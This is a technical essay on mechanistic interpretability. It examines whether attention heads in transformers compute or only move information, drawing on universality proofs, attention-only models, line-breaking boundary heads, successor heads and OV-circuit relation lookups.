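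An MLP can even cause the collapse. In *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026) proved that in an idealised transformer with continuous depth, an MLP with one specially designed neuron can bring almost any set of starting vectors as close together as desired, whatever the attention weights are. According to *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024), normalisation can prevent collapse for some value matrices, though Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas thought it played no role. It is therefore too simple to say that attention makes positions alike and MLPs keep them apart.

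### Is attention a universal approximator?

A type of network is a universal approximator if it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes, given a suitable choice of size and weights. MLPs have this property for inputs of fixed size. The first proof for transformers, which *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reviews, used both attention and MLPs.

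In *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that two layers of softmax attention, together with linear maps, can approximate any continuous function. They use a head as a lookup table. To approximate a number y between 0 and 1, they place evenly spaced anchors at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The QK circuit gives the highest score to the anchor nearest to y, and the OV circuit returns that anchor's value. If y is 0.34, the head returns about 0.3, and more anchors make the answer more precise. If y is a linear function of the token vector, cut off at 0 and 1, the head behaves like a ReLU with an upper limit. Many such functions can be combined to approximate any continuous function.

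*Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the attention needed for universal approximation to one layer with a single head. The largest of several linear functions of the input determines which region the input belongs to, and the head returns the value stored for that region.

The proofs in both papers show that attention is universal when it has constants to attend to. The linear maps do more than they would in a normal transformer, although both papers present their assumptions as minimal. The maps act on the whole sequence, so they can mix positions and append new ones that hold constants. In the single-head construction of Hu and colleagues, there must be more anchors than tokens. Like persistent vectors, these anchors give the head keys and values that don't depend on the text.

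The networks can also be enormous. The two-layer proof divides the space of possible inputs into a grid and uses several heads for every grid point. If a text has ten tokens with ten numbers each, and the grid allows ten values per number, there are 10^100 grid points. Proofs of universality often require impractically large networks, which makes them a poor guide to what a model of realistic size can do.

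*Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) proves an expressivity result for a network without MLPs, but its attention uses ReLU instead of softmax. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (May 2026) still describes the specific role of softmax attention in what transformers can express as "elusive".

*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan et al., 2026) considers attention without the added constants, for a text with only one token. The softmax of a single score is always 1, so each attention layer just multiplies the token's vector by a fixed matrix. The whole network is then linear, apart from one rescaling factor per layer from normalisation. An MLP, by contrast, can apply thousands of separate nonlinear functions to the same vector.

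The limit is less strict for longer texts, where the attention pattern can vary. In a model that reads from left to right, a start-of-text marker could also act as a bias token. The marker can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every text.

A head's output, before the final projection, is always a weighted average of the value vectors, but an average can carry the result of a computation if the weights depend on the input. The head that computed AND is one example. In the neuron construction, the output of 1.76 is a weighted average of 2 and 0, and it is also SiLU(2). Ndubuaku and colleagues also point out the averaging and infer that an attention layer only "selects and transports" what is in the context, but that doesn't follow.

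### What training finds

Huben and Morris left open whether attention-only transformers could compete with ordinary ones in practice. Ndubuaku and colleagues tested this with small models trained on 105 billion tokens, mostly from a synthetic dataset rich in reasoning. Their main attention-only model had 20 layers and 24 million parameters, with skip connections and normalisation but no persistent vectors. They compared it with three standard transformers:

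| Standard model has the same | Parameters | Blocks | Attention-only model's extra loss (nats) | Its extra perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 24 million | 4 | 0.0055 | 0.6% |
| Training compute | 43 million | 9 | 0.263 | 30% |
| Depth | 87 million | 20 | 0.470 | 60% |

The extra perplexity in the last column is calculated from the loss. The first row uses two of the three pairs of training runs. In the third pair, the attention-only model did better, but the standard model's training had become unstable.

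Deleting the MLPs hurts performance, but using their parameters for more attention layers closes nearly all of the gap. This supports the suspicion that Sukhbaatar and colleagues' model without persistent vectors did badly partly because it was smaller. Attention uses compute less efficiently, since the attention-only model needed about twice as much per token as the standard model with the same number of parameters.

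The position vectors did not collapse either, and still used at least 173 of 512 dimensions by one measure. A 48-layer version trained normally. Removing the skip connections from a 20-layer version raised its loss by 0.75 nats, more than deleting the MLPs did.

The remaining gap was mostly on tokens where the context offered little help, so the model had to rely on knowledge in its weights. On science questions that came with a supporting passage, the attention-only model scored 74%, while a standard model with the same number of parameters scored 66%. Ndubuaku and colleagues predicted that the gap would be 0.02 to 0.05 nats on ordinary educational web text, where such tokens are more common, and then measured 0.040. These results fit the view that MLPs are good at storing knowledge. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the gap could be wider in larger models trained on text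 with more facts to remember.

A proof that no weights can compute a given function applies to every trained model with the same architecture, so any attention-only model of the kind that Ndubuaku and colleagues studied is almost linear on a single token. We learn much less about any particular model from a proof that suitable weights exist. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, universality doesn't imply that training will find those weights or that the approximation will hold for longer texts.

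The constructions show what attention can compute, but not whether trained attention does any computing that matters. Universality also doesn't show how a model with both kinds of layer divides the work, since either kind can be universal with the right inputs. The attention-only models give stronger evidence, because their heads learned to do nonlinear work that MLPs would normally share. But those models had no MLPs, and Smithline and Mascioli's experiments showed that attention's share of the work can depend on how the MLP is built. To find out what heads do when MLPs are available, we have to study ordinary trained models.

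## When does choosing where to attend amount to a computation?

If the heads of an ordinary trained model compute anything, they probably do it through the attention score, s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Here i is the query position, where the head writes its output, and j is the key position, which it may read from. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in x_i when x_j is fixed, and vice versa. In the earlier AND example, the score depended on only one of the bits, and the head carried the other. A score can also depend on both positions, which lets a head test for a relation between them.

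### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues developed QK attribution to show what such a test consists of. They first train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a dictionary that rewrites each vector in the residual stream as a sum of a few features. If feature a has direction v_a and strength f_a(i) at position i, then x_i is roughly Σ_a f_a(i) v_a. Doing the same for x_j and multiplying out gives

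s_ij ≈ Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (v_aᵀ W_QK v_b)

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. The strengths depend on the text, while the number in brackets is a fixed weight for that pair. (The exact sum also has terms for biases and for whatever the SAE fails to reproduce.)

Suppose a head gives the pairs yellow–banana and red–tomato a weight of +5, and the pairs red–banana and yellow–tomato a weight of −5. With the colour at the query position and the fruit at the key position, the score is 5 if they match and −5 if they don't. Neither position alone contains the information about whether they match, and, as with AND, the score can't be calculated by adding one number for the colour to another for the fruit.

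The score never enters the residual stream, so the head can pass on the result only through its attention weights. Suppose the only other token it can attend to is a start-of-text marker that scores 0 and from which the head writes nothing. The weight on the fruit is then 0.993 for a match and 0.007 for a mismatch. The head writes the same vector at nearly full size for a match and close to zero for a mismatch, so later layers can read the answer from the vector's size.

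Real heads add up many such tests. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, has to predict "Sue" when a text that has already mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" reaches "Aunt Mary" again. The relevant heads match a "Mary" feature with a "token after 'Mary'" feature. They also independently match a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at one position with the same feature at the other. Kamath and colleagues found that the cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little.

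QK attribution explains a single attention score but not the whole attention pattern, which depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. A head may attend to a word mainly because every other word scored low. Kamath and colleagues can see negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

### Comparing a count with a width

The most detailed study of a head that compares two quantities is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line of text will end. Models have to predict this because many of the texts they learn from, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width.

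In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line has reached 42 with the words "also called". The word "tin" would still fit, but "aluminum" would not, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum". It receives only token numbers, without character lengths. It therefore has to count the characters in the current line, estimate the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

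Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Each newline token encodes the width of the line it ends, on a similar curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the character count at the current token with the line width at an earlier newline. The current token is at the query position, and the newline is at the key position.

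A simplified version with the counts on a circle shows how the comparison works. Write i for the character count and k for the line width, and give every number n an angle θ(n) of 6n degrees. The current token holds (cos θ(i), sin θ(i)), and the newline holds (cos θ(k), sin θ(k)). If W_QK rotates the first vector by a further θ(ε), where ε is a fixed number of characters, the score is

cos θ(i + ε) cos θ(k) + sin θ(i + ε) sin θ(k) = cos θ(i + ε − k)

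The score peaks when exactly ε characters remain. Like the Clock algorithm for modular addition, it uses products of coordinates, but here the products arise within the attention score. In the table, ε is 5, the score is multiplied by 40, and the rest of the attention goes to a position with a fixed score of 36.

| Characters so far (i) | Line width (k) | Characters remaining | cos θ(i + 5 − k) | Weight on the newline |
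|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 30 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | −0.50 | below 0.001 |

A count of 25 gets almost all of the attention or almost none, depending on the width. The same head works for every width on the circle because the score depends only on the difference between the count and the width.

Haiku's boundary heads do much the same on their more complicated curve. In an archival version of the paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) report that the directions for counts and widths are weakly aligned in the residual stream, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key weights, the highest similarities reach about 1, and each count aligns best with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

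In the circle example, one head can't distinguish every number of characters remaining. A cosine is symmetric, so the head in the table gives the same score with 2 characters remaining as with 8. A second head with ε = 15 would separate these two cases, scoring them 0.21 and 0.74. One of Haiku's boundary heads also responds about equally to 5 and 17 characters remaining, but boundary heads usually come in sets of about three per layer, each with its own offset. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but their sum traces a two-dimensional curve that separates the different distances.

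Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a head could not do this with counts stored along one dimension. They argue first that multiplying two plain numbers gives a result that keeps growing and has no natural threshold. This isn't quite right, since a head that also has a constant can produce the score i − k by addition. Their second reason is more convincing. Keeping 150 values far enough apart on a single line to survive noise would require very long vectors for the high counts, and normalisation would squeeze those together again. A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinct while keeping all the vectors about the same length.

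### Building the count

The character count also comes mainly from attention. In a construction by Gurnee and colleagues, one head counts by giving a weight α to each token since the last newline and the rest of its attention to the newline. It writes nothing for the newline and, for every other token, a vector whose length is proportional to its character count. With α = 0.1 and tokens of 3, 5 and 4 characters, the output has length 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. At this weight, the head runs out of attention after ten tokens, so longer lines would need more heads.

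Roughly, each of Haiku's heads attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head in layer 0, the model's first layer, switches after about four tokens. While it attends to the newline, its output favours counts from 5 to 20 and suppresses counts from 30 to 80. Once it no longer attends to the newline, it favours a count of about 40, which it adjusts down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long.

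Each head in layer 0 therefore makes a crude estimate, and its output lies nearly along a straight line. Only the sum of these outputs forms the curve. Five heads in layer 0 predict the character count with an R² of 0.93 (1 is perfect). Adding heads from layer 1, which also read layer 0's estimate, brings the total to 11 heads and the R² to 0.97.

Several interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream that holds the count, the model's prediction error rose greatly where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average vector for a count of 42 with the average for other counts. Doing this in the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Changing the estimate of the characters remaining had similar effects.

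They also used their account to predict a way to make the model err. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in records of code changes, where it can mark a new place to count from. Putting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of 180 other two-character strings disrupted the prediction much less, and the most disruptive ones tended to draw away the attention of the same heads. Because this test changes only the text, the effect can't come from an unnatural activation.

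### Open models match in part

The count curve also appears in many models with public weights, though its location and clarity vary. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested models from five families on text wrapped at 150 characters. The probe column gives the best R² for a linear regression that predicts the count from a single layer.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer |
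|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| GPT-2 family | 12.3% to 19.7% | 0.36 (smallest model) | 6 |

The probe never worked best in either of the first two layers, whereas Haiku has an accurate count almost immediately. The probe also reached only 0.49 in Gemma-3-4B, although the Gemma-3 models predicted between 64% and 75% of the line breaks. These probes show where a count is easy to read, but T-Tech didn't test whether any head compares that count with the line width.

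Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does use the curve. Removing three dimensions that hold it sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions did not. But a neater curve alone helped little. Training the model on line breaks cut its average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, and training it only to make the curve a neater helix cut the error to 7.3. When they copied just the neater helix from either trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9. The messier curve is therefore not the main cause of the original model's errors, and training must also have improved something else.

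In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on line breaks and found that the count curve appeared at the same time as accurate predictions. Removing the curve had no effect early in training, but did more damage as the curve took shape.

The closest match to the boundary heads comes from a different task. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output was largest just before the sentence was due to end. As in Haiku, each head was most active over its own part of the countdown.

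The model also uses these heads when the prompt doesn't state a length. If a prompt contains several random strings of equal length, the token that closes each string holds its length, and the model predicts that the next string will be equally long. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing tokens of two strings of 30 to 50 characters with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually ended the third string at about the shorter length. In two of the three heads, the query for a position in the string was most similar to the key for a string of that length. The third head matched early positions with longer lengths, which fits its earlier peak. Replacing the activations shows which tokens hold the length, but the evidence for what the heads do comes from the size of their outputs and the similarity between their queries and keys.

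The same heads were active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and the cells of text tables. This makes sense if a head tests a difference between two numbers, because the same test works whatever the numbers measure.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, got less consistent results when they looked for twisted curves in other tasks. They scored each head by how much its query weights rearranged the distances between the average vectors for different values. For indentation levels in Python code, the highest score in Qwen3-4B was 0.80, and the heads kept the levels in order. In two Gemma-2 models, the highest scores were 0.21 and 0.33. For the size of numbers, Qwen3-4B again had a high score (0.72), but the heads did not keep the numbers in order. For the nesting depth of brackets, no model scored above 0.13.

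These low scores are weak evidence about whether boundary heads exist in the Gemma models. A pure rotation leaves distances unchanged, so the boundary head in the circle example would score exactly 0. Bassi and Tomar also examined only the query side, which can't show whether a head compares two quantities. Their results suggest that models differ in how they arrange ordered values, even when a probe can read those values equally well.

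### Checking an answer without working it out

Line breaking compares two numbers. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Haiku that seem to check whether a statement is true. Given a yes-or-no question about whether the color of a banana is yellow, the model outputs "Yes", and it outputs "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". They found no clear evidence for the mechanism one would expect, in which the model first recalls the color of a banana and then compares it with the color in the question.

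Instead, they found two sets of attention heads, which they call concordance heads and discordance heads. In both sets, the query comes from the color's position and the key from the position of "banana". The pair yellow–banana raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while red–banana does the opposite. When a concordance head attends to "banana", it writes a feature for plausible properties of things, whereas a discordance head writes one for statements that don't fit. Later features for correct and incorrect answers build on these.

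To test this, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" feature, but only in the query input to these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of one such head could also flip the answer. They had to steer the concordance heads more strongly to turn a "No" into a "Yes" than they had to steer the discordance heads to turn a "Yes" into a "No". They suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that one failed check is enough for a "No".

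The same heads appear to check sums. For "18+5=23?", they attend from "23" to "5". The query side has a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5, which raises the concordance heads' scores when paired with "5" and lowers them when paired with "6". Again, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model first added 18 and 5 and then compared the result with 23. The model may still do so in a way their features don't capture, and they call their conclusion preliminary.

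We can also check this from the weights, without using features. If W_QK multiplies a direction v by a factor λ (its eigenvalue), and both positions hold v, their score is vᵀ W_QK v = λ|v|². A positive λ therefore favours positions that hold the same thing, while a negative λ favours positions that don't. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues tended to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads.

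### Picking the right option

Multiple-choice questions look similar, but the correct option is already marked by the time the relevant heads read it. For the question of when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers "B". The tokens of option B carry a "correct answer" feature. At the end of the prompt, a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question pairs with the "correct answer" feature, so the heads attend to option B and copy its letter. A bias on the query side makes the heads favour correct answers even when the prompt contains no multiple-choice question.

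Kamath and colleagues changed the model's choice by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to A or C. So the heads use this feature, but something else has already evaluated the options. They could only partly trace how the feature arises, because their SAEs failed to reproduce parts of the activations, which obscured the contributions from other positions.

### Attending to the odd one out

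A head can also attend to whatever fails to match. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in the middle layers of Haiku that does this with places. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and then say that all of them are in a certain country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. If the head ignored which country each city is in, we would expect about 20%.

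Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. After they subtracted the averages, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. The head therefore suppresses the country's own four cities rather than favoring the foreign one, and softmax gives the foreign city the attention they lose. If these similarities were multiplied by 10, each of the four would score −4.7 and the foreign city 0.1, so the foreign city would receive 97% of the attention that the five cities share.

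In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, but the head's query and key weights reverse the sign. That makes it hard to describe the head as following an existing similarity.

A less artificial example was harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. But with the other 51 African countries, the median weight was only 0.27, so naming a country other than Zambia doesn't fully explain the original 0.87.

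### One head, several roles

On ordinary text, same-set suppression was often hard to recognise. Some of the passages that activated the head most weren't about places, and others listed places from one region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they found part of what the head does with places. They also warn that a head's behaviour on all text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

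One of the heads from the line-breaking study is a clear example. It attends from a newline to the previous newline to help measure the line width, but it also has two unrelated roles, attending from the second piece of a split word to the first and doing the same within years, which are split into two tokens such as "1" and "776". The three roles form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. A role's limits may not be obvious even when the role itself seems to be. The head attends strongly within years from 1000 to 1986 but not within later ones, which neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had revealed.

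The multiple-choice head also works on other kinds of text. It picks out and copies relevant content in dialogues and in examples of texts labelled by sentiment, and none of the passages that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues think these behaviors may reflect a single general role, but they can't yet describe that role precisely enough to test it.

The findings from interventions on the narrow tasks still hold, because a head that compares a count with a width does so even if it also joins up split words. But a head may compute in one role and only copy in another, so we can't count how many heads compute by looking at what each one did in a single study.

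### Did the MLPs do the work first?

Someone who holds that attention only moves information could reply that in all these cases MLPs had already prepared the features, so the heads only selected among them. This reply is more convincing in some cases than in others.

It works worst for line breaking. The heads in layer 0 read the token vectors before any MLP has acted, and five of them already give a good estimate of the count. Gurnee and colleagues also report that attention outputs affect the representation of the count four times as much as MLP outputs do. In the open models, the count is clearest a few layers later, so MLPs have more opportunity to contribute. But even if MLPs had built both the count and the width, the boundary heads would still compute the number of characters remaining by comparing the two. MLPs may well then determine whether the next word fits. Late in the model,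 the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so this step takes only a sum and a threshold, which a single neuron can provide.

For the multiple-choice question, the reply is mostly right. Whatever put the "correct answer" feature on option B did the difficult part, and the heads found the mark and copied the letter. (It may not have been an MLP alone, since judging an option requires information from the question.)

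The sum example falls in between. A feature for an interval of 5 at "23" suggests that some earlier step has already related 23 to 18, which is most of the arithmetic. The head only has to compare that interval with the 5 in the question. In the banana example, less seems to be computed in advance, because the features are just a color and a fruit, and the head's weights determine which pairs fit. However, the vector for "banana" may already contain its color, as the vector for "Iron Man" contained "Marvel" in the work on factual recall. The head would then be comparing one color with another.

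Same-set suppression also relies on earlier knowledge, since the residual stream already places cities close to their own countries. The head adds the test for not belonging. In the Zambian passage, another attention head brought the relevant feature to the position this head read, although an MLP may have originally produced that feature.

A broader version of the reply applies to every case. Whatever the score tests, the head only decides how strongly to write a vector that comes from the position it attends to, so one could call even the boundary heads selective rather than computational. But an MLP neuron also only decides how strongly to write a fixed vector. If that counts as computing when a neuron responds to a AND b, it should count when a head responds to five characters remaining. The claim that attention in trained models does no computing that matters to the task is therefore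 false, at least for line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The weaker claim that attention primarily moves information could still be true, because researchers chose these heads for tasks in which the comparison matters, and most of a model's heads may make no such comparison.

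## When does a head change the information it carries?

The heads that compare a count with a width compute through their attention patterns. A head can also use W_OV to change the information it carries. If the model encodes its inputs suitably, a single multiplication by W_OV can turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or a country into its capital.

### A matrix as a lookup table

Suppose a week has only three days, where Monday is (1, 0, 0), Tuesday is (0, 1, 0) and Wednesday is (0, 0, 1). Let W be the matrix with rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Multiplying W by Monday's vector gives W's first column, (0, 1, 0), which is Tuesday. W also sends Tuesday to Wednesday and Wednesday to Monday, so it is a lookup table with one column per entry.

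For longer vectors the recipe is

W = Σ_x u_f(x) e_xᵀ

where e_x is the vector for input x and u_f(x) is the vector for the right answer. If the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying W by e_x gives exactly u_f(x).

The three-day matrix has rank 3, one for each entry. A real head's W_OV usually has a rank of at most 64 or 128, so it can't reproduce thousands of unrelated answers exactly. But a language model doesn't need exact answers, because the right token only has to get the highest logit. Suppose all seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle. A rank-2 matrix can then map each day to the next by rotating the circle 51.4 degrees. The right day scores 1 and the days on either side score 0.62. With 100 items on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, and a little noise would cause mistakes.

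This doesn't require circles. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a matrix of rank m can store roughly m × d associations between random vectors with d entries, if an association counts as stored when the correct answer scores highest. For a head of rank 64 in a model with vectors of 4,096 entries, that is about 260,000 associations, although the theorem leaves out logarithmic factors that could reduce this a lot. The theorem also assumes that no two inputs share an answer, which is true of countries and their capitals but not of countries and their continents.

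### Two inputs at once

A linear map handles each part of a sum separately, since W(x + y) = Wx + Wy. Suppose a head with a fixed attention pattern carries a country and a relation together, and needs to produce "Paris" for France and capital, "French" for France and language, and "Cairo" and "Arabic" for the same two relations with Egypt. No W can do this exactly, for the same reason no W could produce AND. The vectors for Paris and Arabic would need to have the same sum as those for French and Cairo.

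But if only the top score matters, there is a way around this. Let W send each word to the sum of all the answers it is compatible with:

| Possible answer | Score from "France" | Score from "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cairo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Arabic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paris gets the highest score. The head only writes a mixture of candidates, and the nonlinear step of picking the highest-scoring one happens when the model selects a token.

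This trick doesn't work for every combination. Suppose a text gives the nationalities of two people, each French or Egyptian, and the model has to answer "same" or "different". Each person adds some amount to the lead of "same" over "different". That lead must be positive for French–French and Egyptian–Egyptian, and negative for the two mixed pairs. The leads for the matching pairs must therefore have a positive sum, and those for the mixed pairs a negative sum. But both sums contain the same four amounts, so they have to be equal. A head with a fixed pattern therefore can't solve this task, even if only the top score counts.

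### Heads that count up by one

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found trained heads that work much like the table of days. A successor head takes a token from an ordered sequence and raises the logit of the next one, such as "February" for "January" or "third" for "second". They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but GPT-2 Large does not have one.

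The test for successor heads used only the model's weights, without running the model on any text. It passed a token's vector through the first MLP, multiplied the result by the head's W_OV, and converted the product into logits. The head passed for that token if the next item in the sequence scored higher than every other item in it. Given "Monday", for example, "Tuesday" had to beat the other days but not the rest of the vocabulary. The test covered eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, days, months and letters, and a successor head had to pass for more than half of the tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scored eight times as high as the next best.

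To study how this head works, Gould and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the first MLP's output. For each number, they looked for the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the successor. Numbers with the same last digit often shared this feature. On average, 58.5% of the numbers ending in a given digit had the same most important feature. When they fed only the feature for numbers ending in 2 into the head, the output favoured numbers ending in 3.

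To check that these "mod-10" features weren't a product of the autoencoder, they trained a linear classifier to read the last digit from number tokens. It gave the right value for 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences, including months and Roman numerals. When they edited the head's input by subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7, the head produced "eighth".

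Edits like this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months, but only when the new digit was larger than the old one. The head is strongly biased towards larger numbers, and the mod-10 features don't reproduce this bias. The features also didn't work for days or letters, so they explain only part of what the head does.

### What happens when the head is missing

On ordinary text, Gould and colleagues replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average. This increased prediction error, and 38% of the increase came from places where the next token continued an ordered sequence. Some of the rest came from acronyms, where the head helps predict "OSD" after attending to "Defense". In 64 passages with numbered lists, this head contributed more to predicting the right next number than any other head.

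Another experiment removed only the head's influence on later layers, and ordered sequences then accounted for just 6.5% of the increase in error. The head's output therefore seems to affect the prediction mostly directly, without needing further computation by a later MLP.

A more recent study found less agreement between models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave three models with about a billion active parameters sequences of five items to continue. Xu picked the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the last item, as successor heads should, and removed them:

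| Model | Accuracy lost without the five heads | Without five random heads from the same layers | Without heads that attend to the previous token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 38 points | 21 points | 28 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2 points | 21 points | 58 points |

In the third model, OLMo 1B, removing the five heads lowered the score by 81 points, but all five were in the first layer, where removing any five heads lowered it by 58 points on average. These results show that models can depend on quite different heads for the same task. They are weak evidence against successor heads, because Xu picked heads by where they attend, not by what their OV circuits write. The top-ranked head in Pythia 1B gave only 7% of its attention to the last item.

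### How much did the first MLP do?

Gould and colleagues tested whether the first MLP does the counting and the head only delivers the result, since the successor score passes each token through that MLP. They predicted the next token directly from the vector after the first MLP, using a trained translation into logits. Fewer than 1% of the predictions were successors. After "Sunday" the prediction was "morning", and after "first" it was "time".

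The MLP does help put the token into a form that a linear map can use. Gould and colleagues found that its output is roughly a sum of two parts, one for the item's place in the sequence and one for the type of sequence. Combining the "second" part of one token with the "month" part of another gave a vector they could decode as "February". This worked for every pair in a held-out set. A successor head could then work like the France table above. Given "February", one part would favour everything in third place and the other would favour months, so "March" would get the highest total.

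However, the split does not quite match how the head uses its input. Given the recombined vectors, the successor head gave the right next item for 90% of the held-out pairs, but for only 12.5% when the place came from a Roman numeral. The head must also use information that the split puts in the wrong part or leaves out.

In this test the MLP processes one token at a time, so its entire effect could in principle be built into the token's starting vector. The MLP provides a better encoding of "Monday", which the head then changes to "Tuesday".

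### Turning "small" into "large"

A successor head applies the same step whenever it attends to a suitable token. To produce antonyms, the model must also detect when one is needed, because most texts that mention something small don't continue with the word "large". Kamath and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small), which the model completes with "grand" (large).

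Anthropic's earlier tracing method had shown features for "small" feeding into features for "large", without explaining why. Kamath and colleagues measured how much of each such connection passed through each head. For a feature with direction v_s at the position the head reads from and one with direction v_t at the position it writes to, this is

f_s f_t (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) A

where f_s and f_t are the features' strengths and A is the attention weight. The part in brackets measures how much of the "large" direction the head writes when it reads "small". A limited set of heads carried most of the connection, so the reversal happens in their OV circuits.

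The QK circuit switches these heads on. Features for "opposite" at the query position raise the attention scores, as do features for adjectives at the key position. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model stopped predicting "grand" and instead predicted "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

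The steering mainly tests the switch, because it changes whether the heads attend to "petit". The return of "petit" suggests that other heads still copy the word when these heads no longer reverse it. W_OV would write "large" for "small" in any text where the heads attended to "small", and the attention pattern determines whether they do.

A linear map can reverse many antonyms at once if the model encodes them suitably. Suppose one dimension is 1 for words about size, and another is −1 for "small" and +1 for "large". A matrix that keeps the first dimension and flips the sign of the second turns "small" (1, −1) into "large" (1, 1). The same matrix would also reverse any other pair that differs only in the sign of the second dimension, without a separate entry for each pair. Kamath and colleagues didn't establish whether Haiku's heads do this or store the pairs one by one.

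### Reading relations from the weights

If OV circuits store relations, it should be possible to find them without choosing a prompt first. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, did this for 20 relations in six models, including antonyms, past tenses and capitals. For each head they computed

M = E W_OV U

where E contains the vectors for all tokens in the vocabulary and U is the matrix that produces logits. (They write vectors as rows, so the order of multiplication is the reverse of the one used so far.) The row for "France" then shows how strongly the head would promote every token if it attended only to the raw vector for "France". They counted a head as implementing a relation if the right answer was near the top of the row for at least 15% of the pairs. "Near the top" usually meant the top 10, or the top 25 in Llama models, which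 have a larger vocabulary.

They compared these scores with the heads' outputs when the models processed sentences such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.86 for antonyms and 0.85 for countries and capitals. It was only 0.36 for the last letter of a word, so what a head does with its input can depend on the context.

Elhelo and Geva then removed the highest-scoring heads for each relation. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

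| Relation | Intact | Without its heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, intact | Other tasks, without the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89% | 89% |
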